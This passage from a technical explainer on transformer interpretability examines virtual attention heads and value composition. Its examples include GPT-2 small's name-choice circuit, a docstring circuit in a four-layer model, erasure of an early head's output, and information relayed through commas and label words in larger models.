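Each virtual head moves information from the first "John" (or the token after it) to the second "John", and then to the final "to". In 7.9∘3.0, for example, head 3.0 moves information about the first "John" to the second, and head 7.9 moves it from there to "to". The four earlier heads and four S-inhibition heads form 16 such pairs, out of the 9,504 in the model. The virtual head ends at "to" because its output there influences the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition.

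A name mover copies "Mary" directly from its position in the first clause, so the answer never passes through these virtual heads. They only help the name mover avoid copying "John".

Some of the chains may be longer. Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 help the induction heads find the right token by affecting their keys. If the induction heads also read the previous-token heads' output and pass it on, some chains are three heads long. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how the induction heads produce their signal, so whether this happens is an open question.

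### What the virtual heads carry

An S-inhibition head could warn the name movers about a name ("avoid John") or about a place ("avoid the first name"). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they replaced the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. For instance, swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. The resulting logit differences were:

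| Name in the token signal | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When the position is reversed, the model prefers "John" even if the token signal is right. The numbers roughly fit the formula 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1 for the repeated name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Position therefore has more than twice as much effect as the token signal.

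The two signals probably travel by different routes. The embedding at the second "John" already contains the name, so an S-inhibition head can move it to the "to" position by itself. But S-inhibition heads don't attend directly to the first "John", so information about that token's position has to reach them through earlier heads.

A further test supports this. The researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that fall. Virtual heads seem to supply the stronger signal and single heads the weaker one. However, this test replaced the whole output of the earlier heads, not just the part that entered the S-inhibition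 heads' values.

It is less clear what the position signal encodes. GPT-2's position embeddings are absolute, so copying one would deliver an absolute position. Yet when the researchers replaced the S-inhibition outputs with those from sentences with longer openings, which move both Johns by the same amount, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56). The signal may therefore encode the distance between the two Johns, or which of the two names came first. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy positions.

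### MLP detours and spare heads

Four MLP layers lie between heads 3.0 and 7.9, and path patching can't rule out that they contribute to the connection between the two heads. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left the model able to do the task, but removing all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers evidently matter together for the task, but these results don't show whether they matter for this connection.

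The rankings in *Every Component Is a Lookup* exclude these detours because they measure only what each earlier head itself adds to the values that the S-inhibition heads read. Across 100 prompts, duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 1 and appeared in 95% of the rankings. Induction heads had a median rank of 2 and appeared in 96%, while previous-token heads had a median rank of 10 and appeared in 21%.

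These rankings leave out the first layer, so they cover head 3.0 but not head 0.1. A high rank alone doesn't prove the model needs a head, but these contributions seem to depend on the task. In a comparison that pooled this connection with two others from the circuit, the expected heads in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated.

Wang and colleagues also removed whole groups of heads, using mean ablation with averages from the comparison texts. The circuit alone achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, but far less without one of these groups:

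| Group removed from the circuit | Logit difference left |
|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token heads, including 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Induction heads, including 5.8 and 5.9 | 0.97 |

The three extra heads have less clear-cut attention patterns and affect the S-inhibition heads' keys. The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect those keys, but seem to hurt performance by doing so. Removing a duplicate-token head therefore removes both a helpful effect through the values and a harmful one through the keys, so the total effect can't be attributed to the virtual heads.

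Spare heads complicate such tests further. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also found redundant routes in GPT-2 small. They traced what determines attention scores, which depend on queries and keys, so their results can't confirm the value connection.

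### A narrow channel between two heads

Composition scores for whole heads don't reveal this connection reliably. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 small often scored no higher than random pairs. They got clearer results by first splitting each OV matrix with the singular value decomposition:

W_OV = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term reads one direction v_i and writes one direction u_i, with strength s_i. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these terms, and a pair of heads may interact strongly through one or two of them while the rest add noise to the overall score.

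Components 1 and 2 (counting from zero) of duplicate-token head 3.0 compose with component 6 of S-inhibition head 7.9 far more than the other 62 components of head 3.0 do. Component 6 reads only one direction, so this part of the virtual head 7.9∘3.0 has rank 1 and moves only one number from each source position.

To find out what the two components of head 3.0 encode, Merullo and colleagues ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with some repeats. The two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. But a signal that only marked a token as repeated would not identify which of the two earlier names the name movers should avoid. The rest of the position signal must have another source, perhaps finer differences within these directions or the induction heads.

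The researchers then added vectors from this two-dimensional subspace to the residual stream at "Mary" or at the first "John", just before the S-inhibition heads. By adding or removing the duplicate mark, they could change which name head 9.9 avoided. Directions from random heads and from other components didn't have this effect.

So later heads do respond to the mark. But the intervention doesn't test V-composition alone, because a vector added to the stream enters the keys of the S-inhibition heads as well as their values. The researchers also didn't add anything at the second "John", which is where the mark that matters is in a normal run.

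They measured the next connection, from the S-inhibition heads to the queries of head 9.9, more precisely. Their inhibition score is the attention head 9.9 gives to "Mary" minus the attention it gives to the first "John". Deleting the best-matching component from one S-inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7% to 14%, but deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept only the best-matching component in each S-inhibition head, and to 0.04 when they kept only the largest component instead.

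In another test, they swapped the outputs of these narrow channels between sentences that differed only slightly. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. All of these figures describe how the name movers use the signal at "to". They can't show how much of that signal came through a virtual head, because the S-inhibition heads also move the name directly from the second "John".

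The S-inhibition heads are also active in ordinary text, where they often attend from a point in a list to earlier items. Merullo and colleagues used this in a task where the model reads a list of objects, then reads all but one of them again, and has to name the missing one. They raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86% by setting the S-inhibition outputs by hand.

### Detecting the repeat before passing it on

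A virtual head works only if both of its heads do, and a model may learn to detect repeated names well before it uses that information. *Detection Without Suppression* follows models through training and finds that accuracy on this task first drops below chance and then recovers. At the low point, Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, chose the right name only 41% of the time. Yet a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) detected whether the name had occurred before with 99% accuracy, using the vector at the second "John".

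A probe scored about 89% even before any training, so finding the information in the stream is weak evidence that the model uses it. At the low point, replacing the second "John" with a name that wasn't a repeat made the model favour "John" less, raising the logit difference by 0.94. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.13. The S-inhibition heads didn't yet have large effects during the dip, though they eventually contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers.

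The trained Pythia-160M may use a relay similar to the one in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues found one S-inhibition head in the model, head 6.6, and an induction head, 4.11, that composes strongly with 6.6 through the values. They left a fuller analysis of this connection for later work. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that models often keep the same algorithm for a task while the heads that carry it out change. A relay could therefore persist even when different pairs of heads provide it.

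### Solving the task without a virtual head

We can't tell from the size of an effect in GPT-2 small whether the task requires a virtual head. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the task. Each text has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a second marker. The model must then give the name that occurred only once. With six names, there are 60 possible texts. The models have an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layers or layer normalisation.

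A model with one layer and one head can't solve the task. It gives each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in the same layer, which can't compose, the model is always right. The output of one head lies closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the output of the other lies closest to the right name minus the wrong one. In a simplified form, for the text "John Mary John":

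```
                 John    Mary
first head        +1      +1
second head       -1      +1
total              0      +2
```

Adhikari's model with two layers of one head each does rely on composition. To see which kind, Adhikari subtracted the first head's output from one input of the second head at a time:

| Input without the first head's output | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% |
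| Values | about 93% |
| Keys | about 27% |

The test on the values removes exactly the virtual head. It leaves the second head's attention pattern unchanged, and without MLP layers or layer normalisation there is nothing else between the heads.

A fall of 93% is 56 of the 60 texts, leaving four correct answers. A model that only lacked information about which name was repeated could still pick the right one about half the time. Without the virtual head, the remaining terms must therefore push the model towards wrong answers, which the virtual head normally corrects. The 93% shows that this model needs its virtual head to do the task, but it isn't the virtual head's share of the work. The falls for the three inputs also add up to far more than 100%, because the model needs several of them at once.

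The two-layer model could have solved the task without a virtual head, as the one-layer model did, by giving each head its own four dimensions of the stream so that the second head didn't read the first head's output. Adhikari takes the model's dependence on a virtual head as a hint that training finds a composed solution more easily than two separate subspaces. A virtual head can therefore be essential to a trained model even when the task could be solved without one, and the same may be true of the relay in GPT-2 small.

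The results from the tiny models don't prove that GPT-2 small could do without its relay, though. In the symbolic task, the repeated name is always in the same position, so a head can find it by position alone. Wang and colleagues' templates put the repeated name in different positions, and ordinary text may have many names or none. Adhikari didn't test the one-layer solution on texts of varying length or structure.

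## What do chained heads do in four-layer models?

In GPT-2 small, the MLP layers between two heads make it hard to tell how much the heads do on their own. This is easier to study in smaller models, and Nanda trained several for interpretability research, including an attention-only model with four layers of eight heads and a four-layer model that also has MLP layers. A model with four layers of eight heads has 384 virtual heads of order 2. In the attention-only model, one of them brings a word to a place where later heads can use it. In the model with MLP layers, several virtual heads together remove what an early head wrote.

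### Predicting the next argument of a function

Python programmers often describe a function's arguments in a docstring, a block of text below the function's first line that lists them in order. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, tested the attention-only model on prompts made from random words, like this one:

```
def f(self, port, color, user, file, limit, mode):
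    """silver garden letter
    :param user: river paint
    :param file: stone music
    :param
```

The next token should be "limit", because "limit" comes after "file" in the definition. The extra arguments "port" and "color" rule out other ways of getting this answer. A model that counted docstring lines would pick the third argument, "user", and one that took the first name not yet described would pick "port". The extra arguments also lowered the model's accuracy from about 75% to 56%. Guessing among the six names would give 17%.

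Five heads do most of the work:

| Head | Position where it writes | What it attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | both "file" tokens, and "limit" | mainly the same token |
| 1.4 | comma after "file" in the definition | "file", just before it |
| 2.0 | "limit" | the comma, just before it |
| 1.4 | last "param" | "file" in the docstring |
| 3.0, 3.6 | last "param" | "limit" |

Head 1.4 appears twice because its behaviour depends on the token it writes to. At a comma, it attends to the comma and the few tokens before it. At "param", it acts as an induction head and attends to the word that followed an earlier "param". At most ordinary words, it attends only to the first token of the text.

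auto_circuit's *Docstring official*, a documentation page for a software library that tests circuits, reproduces Heimersheim's list of the links between these heads. The main ones are:

| Link | Position | Input of the later head |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 → 2.0 | comma after "file" | values |
| 2.0 → 3.0 and 3.6 | "limit" | keys |
| 1.4 → 3.0 and 3.6 | last "param" | queries |
| 0.5 → 1.4 | both "file" tokens | values |
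| 0.5 → 3.0 and 3.6 | "limit" | values |

Head 1.4 feeds into head 2.0's values, so the two form a virtual head, 2.0∘1.4. It moves "file" to the comma after it and then to "limit", two tokens after "file". Elhage and colleagues imagined this pairing of two previous-token heads in 2021. Heimersheim and Janiak call these heads "fuzzy" because they also attend to other nearby tokens.

The virtual head's output stays at "limit", where it becomes part of the keys of heads 3.0 and 3.6. Head 1.4 has copied "file" from the docstring to the last "param", where it becomes part of those heads' queries. The match makes heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to "limit" about twice as much as to the other arguments, and they copy it to the output. So the virtual head helps later heads find the answer but doesn't carry it. The relay in GPT-2 small works similarly, but it affects the later heads' queries instead of their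 keys.

The links from head 0.5 also run through values, but they don't bring in information from other positions. When Heimersheim and Janiak made head 0.5 attend only to the current token, the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the highest wrong name's logit) fell by less than 0.1, even though corrupting the head's output could change the difference by up to 1.1. The head mostly supplies a transformed copy of the current token, so the three-head chain 2.0∘1.4∘0.5 moves "file" over the same two steps as 2.0∘1.4.

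### Following one word through the layers

To find this route, Heimersheim and Janiak replaced parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from a run on an altered prompt. For the relay, the altered prompt had different names in place of "user" and "file" in the definition. If replacing the residual stream at one position lowered the logit difference, the later layers must have relied on information about the original names there. They averaged over 50 prompts and found that the important position moved:

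| Point in the model | Position that matters most |
|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | "file" in the definition |
| Between layers 1 and 2 | comma after "file" |
| Between layers 2 and 3 | "limit" |
| After layer 3 | last "param" |

They then replaced the output of one head at a time. The effect stood out for head 1.4 at the comma and for head 2.0 at "limit". Together with the heads' attention patterns, this is good evidence for a relay through values. Head 2.0's output at "limit" has to identify the preceding name, or the later heads would have nothing to match with the docstring.

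However, "file" itself still mattered somewhat between layers 1 and 2. Head 2.0 may attend broadly enough to read "file" directly as well as through the comma. If so, head 2.0 alone does part of what the virtual head does.

Other heads in the circuit only affect where later heads attend. For example, head 1.4 has to attend to the most recent docstring line, although the names "user" and "file" both follow a "param". Swapping the position embeddings of the two names hardly changed where head 1.4 attended, but swapping the attention patterns of head 0.4 at those names did change it.

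Head 0.4 gives all available tokens roughly the same attention score, so each token's share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer. Each token would get about 5% at the 20th position and 2.5% at the 40th. The head's output therefore indicates how far into the text a name occurs. Head 1.4 can use this position information in its keys, but that is K-composition, so it creates no virtual head.

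The circuit has only three levels of composition, so it isn't obvious why the four-layer model could do the task when a similar three-layer one couldn't. Heimersheim and Janiak think this was a coincidence. They later found that three-layer models with MLP layers could do the task.

### How much of the behaviour the circuit recovers

To test the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the five main heads and three supporting ones (0.2, 0.4 and 1.2), and replaced the outputs of all the other heads with outputs from altered prompts.

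| Heads left working normally | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eight-head circuit | 42% |
| Circuit plus head 1.0 | 48% |
| Circuit plus heads 1.0, 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| Full model | 56% |
| Full model without heads 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight heads recover 64% of the full model's advantage over guessing. In their summary, the researchers more cautiously say the heads recover up to half of the model's performance. The last row shows that some heads make this task harder, so a circuit can match the full model's accuracy without containing everything useful.

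This test keeps every connection among the eight heads, including those that aren't part of the explanation. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested the proposed connections separately in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They also used an automated search that removes connections with little effect on the output.

| What remains | Number of links | Mean logit difference |
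|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
| Eight heads with all their connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Proposed links only | 37 | −1.6 |
| Links found by one automated search | 98 | 0.32 |

Random guessing would also give a negative average, because the measure compares the right name with the best of several wrong ones. A negative value here therefore doesn't mean that the circuit does worse than guessing, but the proposed links clearly leave out connections that the model uses. The search recovered all five main heads, so the list of heads looks more reliable than the list of links.

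The score also depends on how one removes the remaining links. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, got much better results when they replaced what those links carry with averages than when they used values from another prompt. An average over similar prompts keeps everything the prompts have in common, such as the docstring format, and removes only what varies. Results also changed a lot when they limited the circuit to the token positions in the original explanation, and they take the low scores as a sign that the circuit does significant computation at other positions.

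Researchers still use the circuit as a standard example. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) includes it as a reference with 24 links, though the count differs between software tools. The paper warns that copying a published list of links can omit contributions that running whole components would keep.

None of these scores measures the virtual head 2.0∘1.4 by itself. Removing head 1.4 altogether wouldn't either, because that would also remove "file" from the queries at the last "param". A test of the virtual head alone would subtract head 1.4's output at the comma from head 2.0's values and leave everything else unchanged.

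### Removing an earlier head's output

Janiak, Rager and colleagues did make this kind of subtraction in GELU-4L, the four-layer model with MLP layers, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023). They were looking for erasure, in which one component writes something to the residual stream, other components use it, and a later component reads it and writes its negative.

They measured how much of an output b is present in another vector a with the projection ratio:

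PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

If a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means b is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along b's direction. If a is the output of a later component, a negative ratio means part of that output points opposite to b. For example, if b is (2, 0) and a later head writes (−1, 3), the ratio is −2/4 = −0.5. The later head cancels half of b and also writes in a direction perpendicular to it.

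Head 0.2 (unrelated to head 0.2 in the docstring model) stood out on 300 random samples of the model's training data. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed close to 1 through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2.

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output. In the median case, they together cancelled 90.7% of that output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the six heads sometimes more than cancelled it.

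The six heads could still be writing a fixed vector that happens to point opposite to head 0.2's output, rather than responding to it. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the values of the layer-2 heads but left their queries and keys unchanged. The heads attended to the same places as before but could no longer move what head 0.2 had written. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. They estimate that about 85% of the removal in this layer depends on V-composition.

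The subtraction removes the six virtual heads that start at head 0.2 and end in layer 2, apart from any effect on the scale used in layer normalisation. Indirect routes, such as those through an MLP layer, remain and may account for some of the other 15%. When the researchers blocked the removal in layer 2, the ratio fell further after that layer, so later components seem to remove some of the output too.

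### Why the early head gets too much credit

Direct logit attribution is a common way to measure what a component contributes to a prediction. It applies the unembedding to the component's output as if no later layer changed that output. For an attention head, this measures the head's own term in the path expansion and leaves out the virtual heads that start with that head.

Suppose an early head writes 2 units along some direction at every position, and the unembedding turns each unit into 1.5 points of logit difference in favour of "bottom" over "top". Six later heads read this direction, and each writes −0.15 times what it reads. Together they write −0.9 × 2 = −1.8 units.

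```
                           units written    logit difference
early head alone               +2.0              +3.0
six virtual heads              −1.8              −2.7
sum                            +0.2              +0.3
```

If the rest of the model contributes 1.0, the total logit difference is 1.3. Direct logit attribution assigns 3.0 to the early head, more than twice the total, and makes the six later heads appear to strongly suppress "bottom". But removing the early head would lower the logit difference by only 0.3, because its output and the negative copies would disappear together.

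The virtual heads have a negative sign because the later heads' OV matrices reverse this direction. They still move information through values, but what they write nearly cancels the early head's first-order term. Measuring paths by length would also be misleading here, because the virtual heads might lower the loss considerably when added after the single heads, even though they only undo one of them.

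Janiak and colleagues found this pattern in the real model. At every position in 30 texts, they took the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens and compared head 0.2's direct effect on it with the effect of the six virtual heads. To isolate the virtual heads, they removed head 0.2's output from the layer-2 heads' values and subtracted the resulting outputs from the heads' normal outputs. The two effects had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the virtual heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's direct effect.

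The researchers also built prompts for which direct logit attribution would be misleading. They looked for tokens whose unembedding directions line up with head 0.2's output, including "bottom" and "Church", and wrote prompts in which the model predicts them. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for example, the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07. Under direct logit attribution, head 0.2 appears to contribute considerably to this preference.

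But the credit stayed almost the same when the researchers gave head 0.2 unrelated text, so the head can't have worked out from the prompt that "bottom" was the right answer. When they did the same with the other heads with the largest direct effects, those effects changed greatly. Janiak and colleagues chose the four prompts to produce this failure, so the prompts don't show how often the method misleads in practice.

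The stability of head 0.2's effect also suggests how heads that attend to different tokens can cancel its output. A head in layer 2 that reads from an earlier position subtracts what head 0.2 wrote there, which would be no use if the output varied a lot between positions. But suppose head 0.2 writes nearly the same vector v everywhere. Like a bias, v would pass through any attention pattern unchanged. Leaving out layer normalisation, the stream then contains

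v + (W_2 + W_3 + … + W_7) v

where W_2 to W_7 are the OV matrices of the six heads. The sum is close to zero if these matrices together turn v into roughly −v, whatever the six attention patterns look like.

### Erasure and self-repair

Erasure can make a model seem to compensate for damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation, minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. If we apply the same formula to the logit difference in the example above, removing the early head gives −0.3 − (−3.0) = 2.7. The result is positive because the later heads no longer have the early head's output to cancel, not because they have taken over its work.

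Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but its size varied greatly between tokens, and it sometimes overcompensated for the removed head. Virtual heads are only one possible cause. A small set of neurons in the MLP layers can also erase earlier outputs, and layer normalisation may account for about 30% of the effect. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions.

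A head can also counteract earlier heads by changing where it attends in response to their output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that oppose the name movers in the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary". The name movers' output influences how much these later heads attend to the names, and the two heads explain 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed. This is composition through attention, so it isn't a negative virtual head, though both reduce an earlier head's effect.

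### Freeing space or correcting predictions

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some components might free space in the residual stream by clearing information that later layers no longer need. Space is limited in GELU-4L, where 32 heads and four MLP layers share a 512-dimensional stream.

The results of Janiak and colleagues fit this idea, since the removal is consistent across texts and involves most of the heads in one layer. But they measured only the writing and the removal. Memory management would also require earlier layers to use head 0.2's output before it disappears, and later layers to put something else in the space. They present their finding as a case study of one head in one model and don't claim that it is typical.

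Erasure could also be a by-product of how models refine predictions. According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer adjusts the current prediction a little, so later layers may counteract earlier ones that pushed it too far. Rushing and Nanda call this hypothesis speculative but report preliminary evidence for it, and note that self-repair would follow as a side effect. The hypothesis could apply to head 0.2, whose output favours tokens such as "bottom" whatever the text is about. Removing that output would improve predictions even if no later layer needed the space.

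If the heads are correcting predictions, they need to cancel only the part of the output that affects the logits, whereas freeing memory requires clearing the whole vector. The six heads cancelled 90.7% of the vector but only about 61% of its effect on the logit differences, which slightly favours the memory explanation. This comparison is weak because the two figures come from different calculations and the 61% counts only what passes through the virtual heads.

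A more direct test would be to block the removal in layer 2 and subtract the leftover output just before the unembedding. If predictions returned to normal, the removal would matter only for the logits. If they stayed worse, the leftover output must have disrupted the layers in between. The memory explanation predicts this disruption, but it could also happen because those layers were never trained on such inputs.

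## When larger models relay information through an intermediate token, is that a virtual head?

In the docstring circuit, information about the word "file" reached "limit" through the comma between them. Researchers have found a similar pattern in much larger models, where information from one part of a text collects at a token such as a comma and later reaches the end of the text. This looks like the work of virtual heads, but most of the experiments track only which positions the information passes through. They don't establish which heads moved it, or whether it entered a later head through the values rather than the queries or keys.

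### Four conditions

Any two heads in different layers form a virtual head in the path expansion, so the question is whether that virtual head carries information the model uses. For information that travels from position j through position k to position i, this requires four things:

1. An attention head carries the information from j to k.
2. A later head moves it from k to i through its values.
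3. It reaches the later head along the residual stream, without an MLP layer rewriting it at k.
4. Changing what travels along this route, and nothing else, changes the model's output.

The first condition excludes information that was at k from the start, such as the identity of "Potter" in an induction circuit. The second excludes information that enters a key at k and attracts the later head's attention there, while that head moves different information.

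The third condition is the hardest to check. If a head carries "not" to "bad" in the phrase "not bad", a neuron that responds only to the combination could then write "positive" at that position, and a later head could move "positive" to the end of the text. Both heads have moved information, but the virtual head they form delivers only "not". To rule this out, a researcher can change what the earlier head wrote while keeping the MLP outputs at k fixed at their normal values. Subtracting the earlier head's output directly from the later head's values, as Janiak and colleagues did in GELU-4L, isolates the virtual head in a similar way. Attention-only models, such as the docstring model, meet the condition automatically.

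### Label words in a prompt with examples

A prompt can teach a model a classification task by example. It might show one film review labelled "Positive" and another labelled "Negative", then a third for the model to label. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the label words collect information from their examples in early layers, and that the last position reads it from the label words in later layers. They tested this in GPT2-XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters) on classifying sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions.

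To block the first step, they set the label words' attention to all earlier tokens to zero in five layers at a time. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' predictions considerably. Doing it in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen other words, had little effect. So the label words receive important information in the early layers, but the test blocks every head at once and doesn't show which ones are responsible.

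The evidence suggests that the second step relies at least partly on keys. In the later layers, the last position's attention to each label word predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This would happen if the information collected at "Positive" became part of its key, which would be K-composition, as in an induction head. The last position would attend to "Positive" when the new review resembled that example, and then copy the word's identity, which came from the embedding.

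Two further results from Wang and colleagues fit this account. They multiplied the attention on each label word by learned factors, which changed how much the heads read from each word but not what they read. With factors trained on four extra examples per class, GPT2-XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. They also found that the model most often confused the two question types whose label words had the most similar keys.

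Another experiment removed the examples altogether. The researchers stored the vectors at the label words and at formatting such as "Sentiment:", and supplied only these vectors to each layer:

| What the model receives in place of the examples | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed (full examples) | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| Vectors of label words and formatting | 45.0% | 55.6% |
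| Vectors of random other words and formatting | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The best of 20 such random selections | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Label words and formatting as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

For GPT-J, the vectors at the label words and formatting preserve nearly all of the accuracy, far more than the same words do as plain text. The best random selection of vectors came fairly close, so other words probably hold useful information too. Each stored vector supplies both keys and values, so this experiment can't separate their effects. In GPT2-XL, about 20 MLP layers lie between the first five layers and the second half of the network, and any of them could have changed the information the label words had collected.

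### Sentiment at commas and full stops

Commas make a cleaner test because they have no sentiment of their own. If the vector at a comma differs between a happy and an unhappy version of the same text, attention must have brought the difference there.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tested Pythia-2.8b on short stories. In one, John hates parties, Mary loves them, and both are invited to a gala, so the model should continue "John feels very" with "nervous" rather than "excited". The researchers froze the attention patterns and replaced the heads' value vectors at certain positions with those from a story with the preferences reversed. The logit difference fell by 75% when they replaced the values at the whole phrases, including their commas, by 38% when they replaced only those at the words before the commas, and by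 37% when they replaced only those at the two commas.

The commas therefore mattered about as much as all the words before them. Because the attention patterns couldn't change, this effect must have passed through values. That makes it much better evidence for the second condition than the label-word results. Later heads, most importantly head 12.17, moved information from the comma to the second "John" and to "feels", and other heads then moved it from there to the last token. Getting from "hates" to the last token therefore takes at least three moves.

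Stopovers also mattered more over longer distances. The researchers inserted irrelevant text after each preference and compared the effect of replacing values at the full stops with the effect of replacing them at the phrases before:

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

Tigges and colleagues used review sentences built from a template to identify a single direction in the residual stream that distinguishes positive from negative sentiment. They then tested it on real film reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%.

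*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single direction may not capture sentiment fully, so this test could underestimate how much sentiment information the commas hold. The underestimate seems small in these reviews, because replacing the entire vector at each comma with an average lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 18 for the direction alone.

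None of these experiments isolates a particular pair of heads. The researchers came closer in GPT-2 small, with prompts that call a movie "incredible" or "horrible" and end with "Conclusion: This movie is". Heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend from the last "movie" to the words that express an opinion, and heads 8.5 and 9.2 attend from the final position to that "movie". Patching what 7.1 and 7.5 send to these later heads changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%. The effects are small partly because information from the opinion words also reaches the final position directly. These figures measure the effect through the later heads as a whole, not separately through their values and keys.

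MLP layers could also contribute. Tigges and colleagues focused almost entirely on attention heads, but they found neurons in GPT-2 small that write along the sentiment direction in response to combinations of words. One is active on "but" when it follows "not bad". In phrases such as "You never fail", the vector at "fail" changes from negative to positive over the layers, and they suspect that MLP layers play a large part in this.

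### Choosing the correct option

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers "B" when asked in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Anthropic researchers had traced this answer back to the letter "B" in the list, but that doesn't explain why the model chose this letter. They suggested a mechanism with four steps:

1. A head copies "B" to the token "1945".
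2. The model marks "1945" as a correct answer.
3. At the end of the prompt, a head finds this mark, attends to "1945" and copies "B" from there.
4. Later heads use the copied "B" to attend to the original letter "B".

The first and third steps would together form a virtual head that moves information from the letter to "1945" and then to the end of the prompt. In the fourth step, later heads would use its output in their queries, much as in the GPT-2 small circuit that picks a name.

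Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to test the part about attention. They split the residual stream into features and calculated how much each pair, one at the query position and one at the key position, adds to an attention score. The relevant heads tended to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a choice between options. Weakening these features in the keys at option B and strengthening them at option A or C changed the model's answer.

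This supports the idea that heads find the right option by its "correct answer" mark, but it changes only where they attend, so it doesn't show that the letter had already been copied to "1945".

The altered tokens ran from the start of one option's text to the start of the next option's text, so they didn't include the option's own letter. Changing the attention to them still changed the answer, so something at these tokens probably identifies the option. It could be the option's letter or its place in the list, which later heads could use to find the letter.

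A direct test would replace what the first head writes at "1945" with the letter of another option, changing only the values that later heads read from that token. Kamath and colleagues use graphs in which a connection between features can pass through several heads in the same layer but not through a chain of heads in different layers, so a virtual head would appear as separate steps. They also couldn't fully trace how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because much of the information reaching that token from other positions falls outside the features they had identified.

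### Applying a function to new arguments

The most specific evidence comes from a much smaller model. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a transformer with a two-layer encoder, which processes the prompt, and a two-layer decoder, which produces the answer. Each layer has eight heads. The model has to work out a rule from an example and apply it to new symbols:

```
question     A S B
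meanings     A = red     B = blue     D = pink
example      B S D = pink blue pink
answer       blue red blue
```

The function S outputs the colour of the second argument, then the first, then the second again. The model got 94% of unseen problems right.

To produce the first "blue", the model has to find the colour of the third symbol in the question. Encoder head 0.5 moves the information "third in the question" from the "B" in the question to the "B" in "B = blue", and encoder head 1.1 then moves it to "blue". There it enters the keys of the decoder's output head. That head's query specifies "third", so it attends to "blue" and copies it. The virtual head 1.1∘0.5 moves information about a symbol's place in the question, while a different head moves the colour.

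Tang and colleagues extended path patching to chains. They isolated the route from an earlier head through the values of head 1.1 to the keys of the output head, and replaced the other direct inputs to those keys with averages. Then they checked whether the output head still attended to the right colour. Head 0.5 contributed most among the earlier heads.
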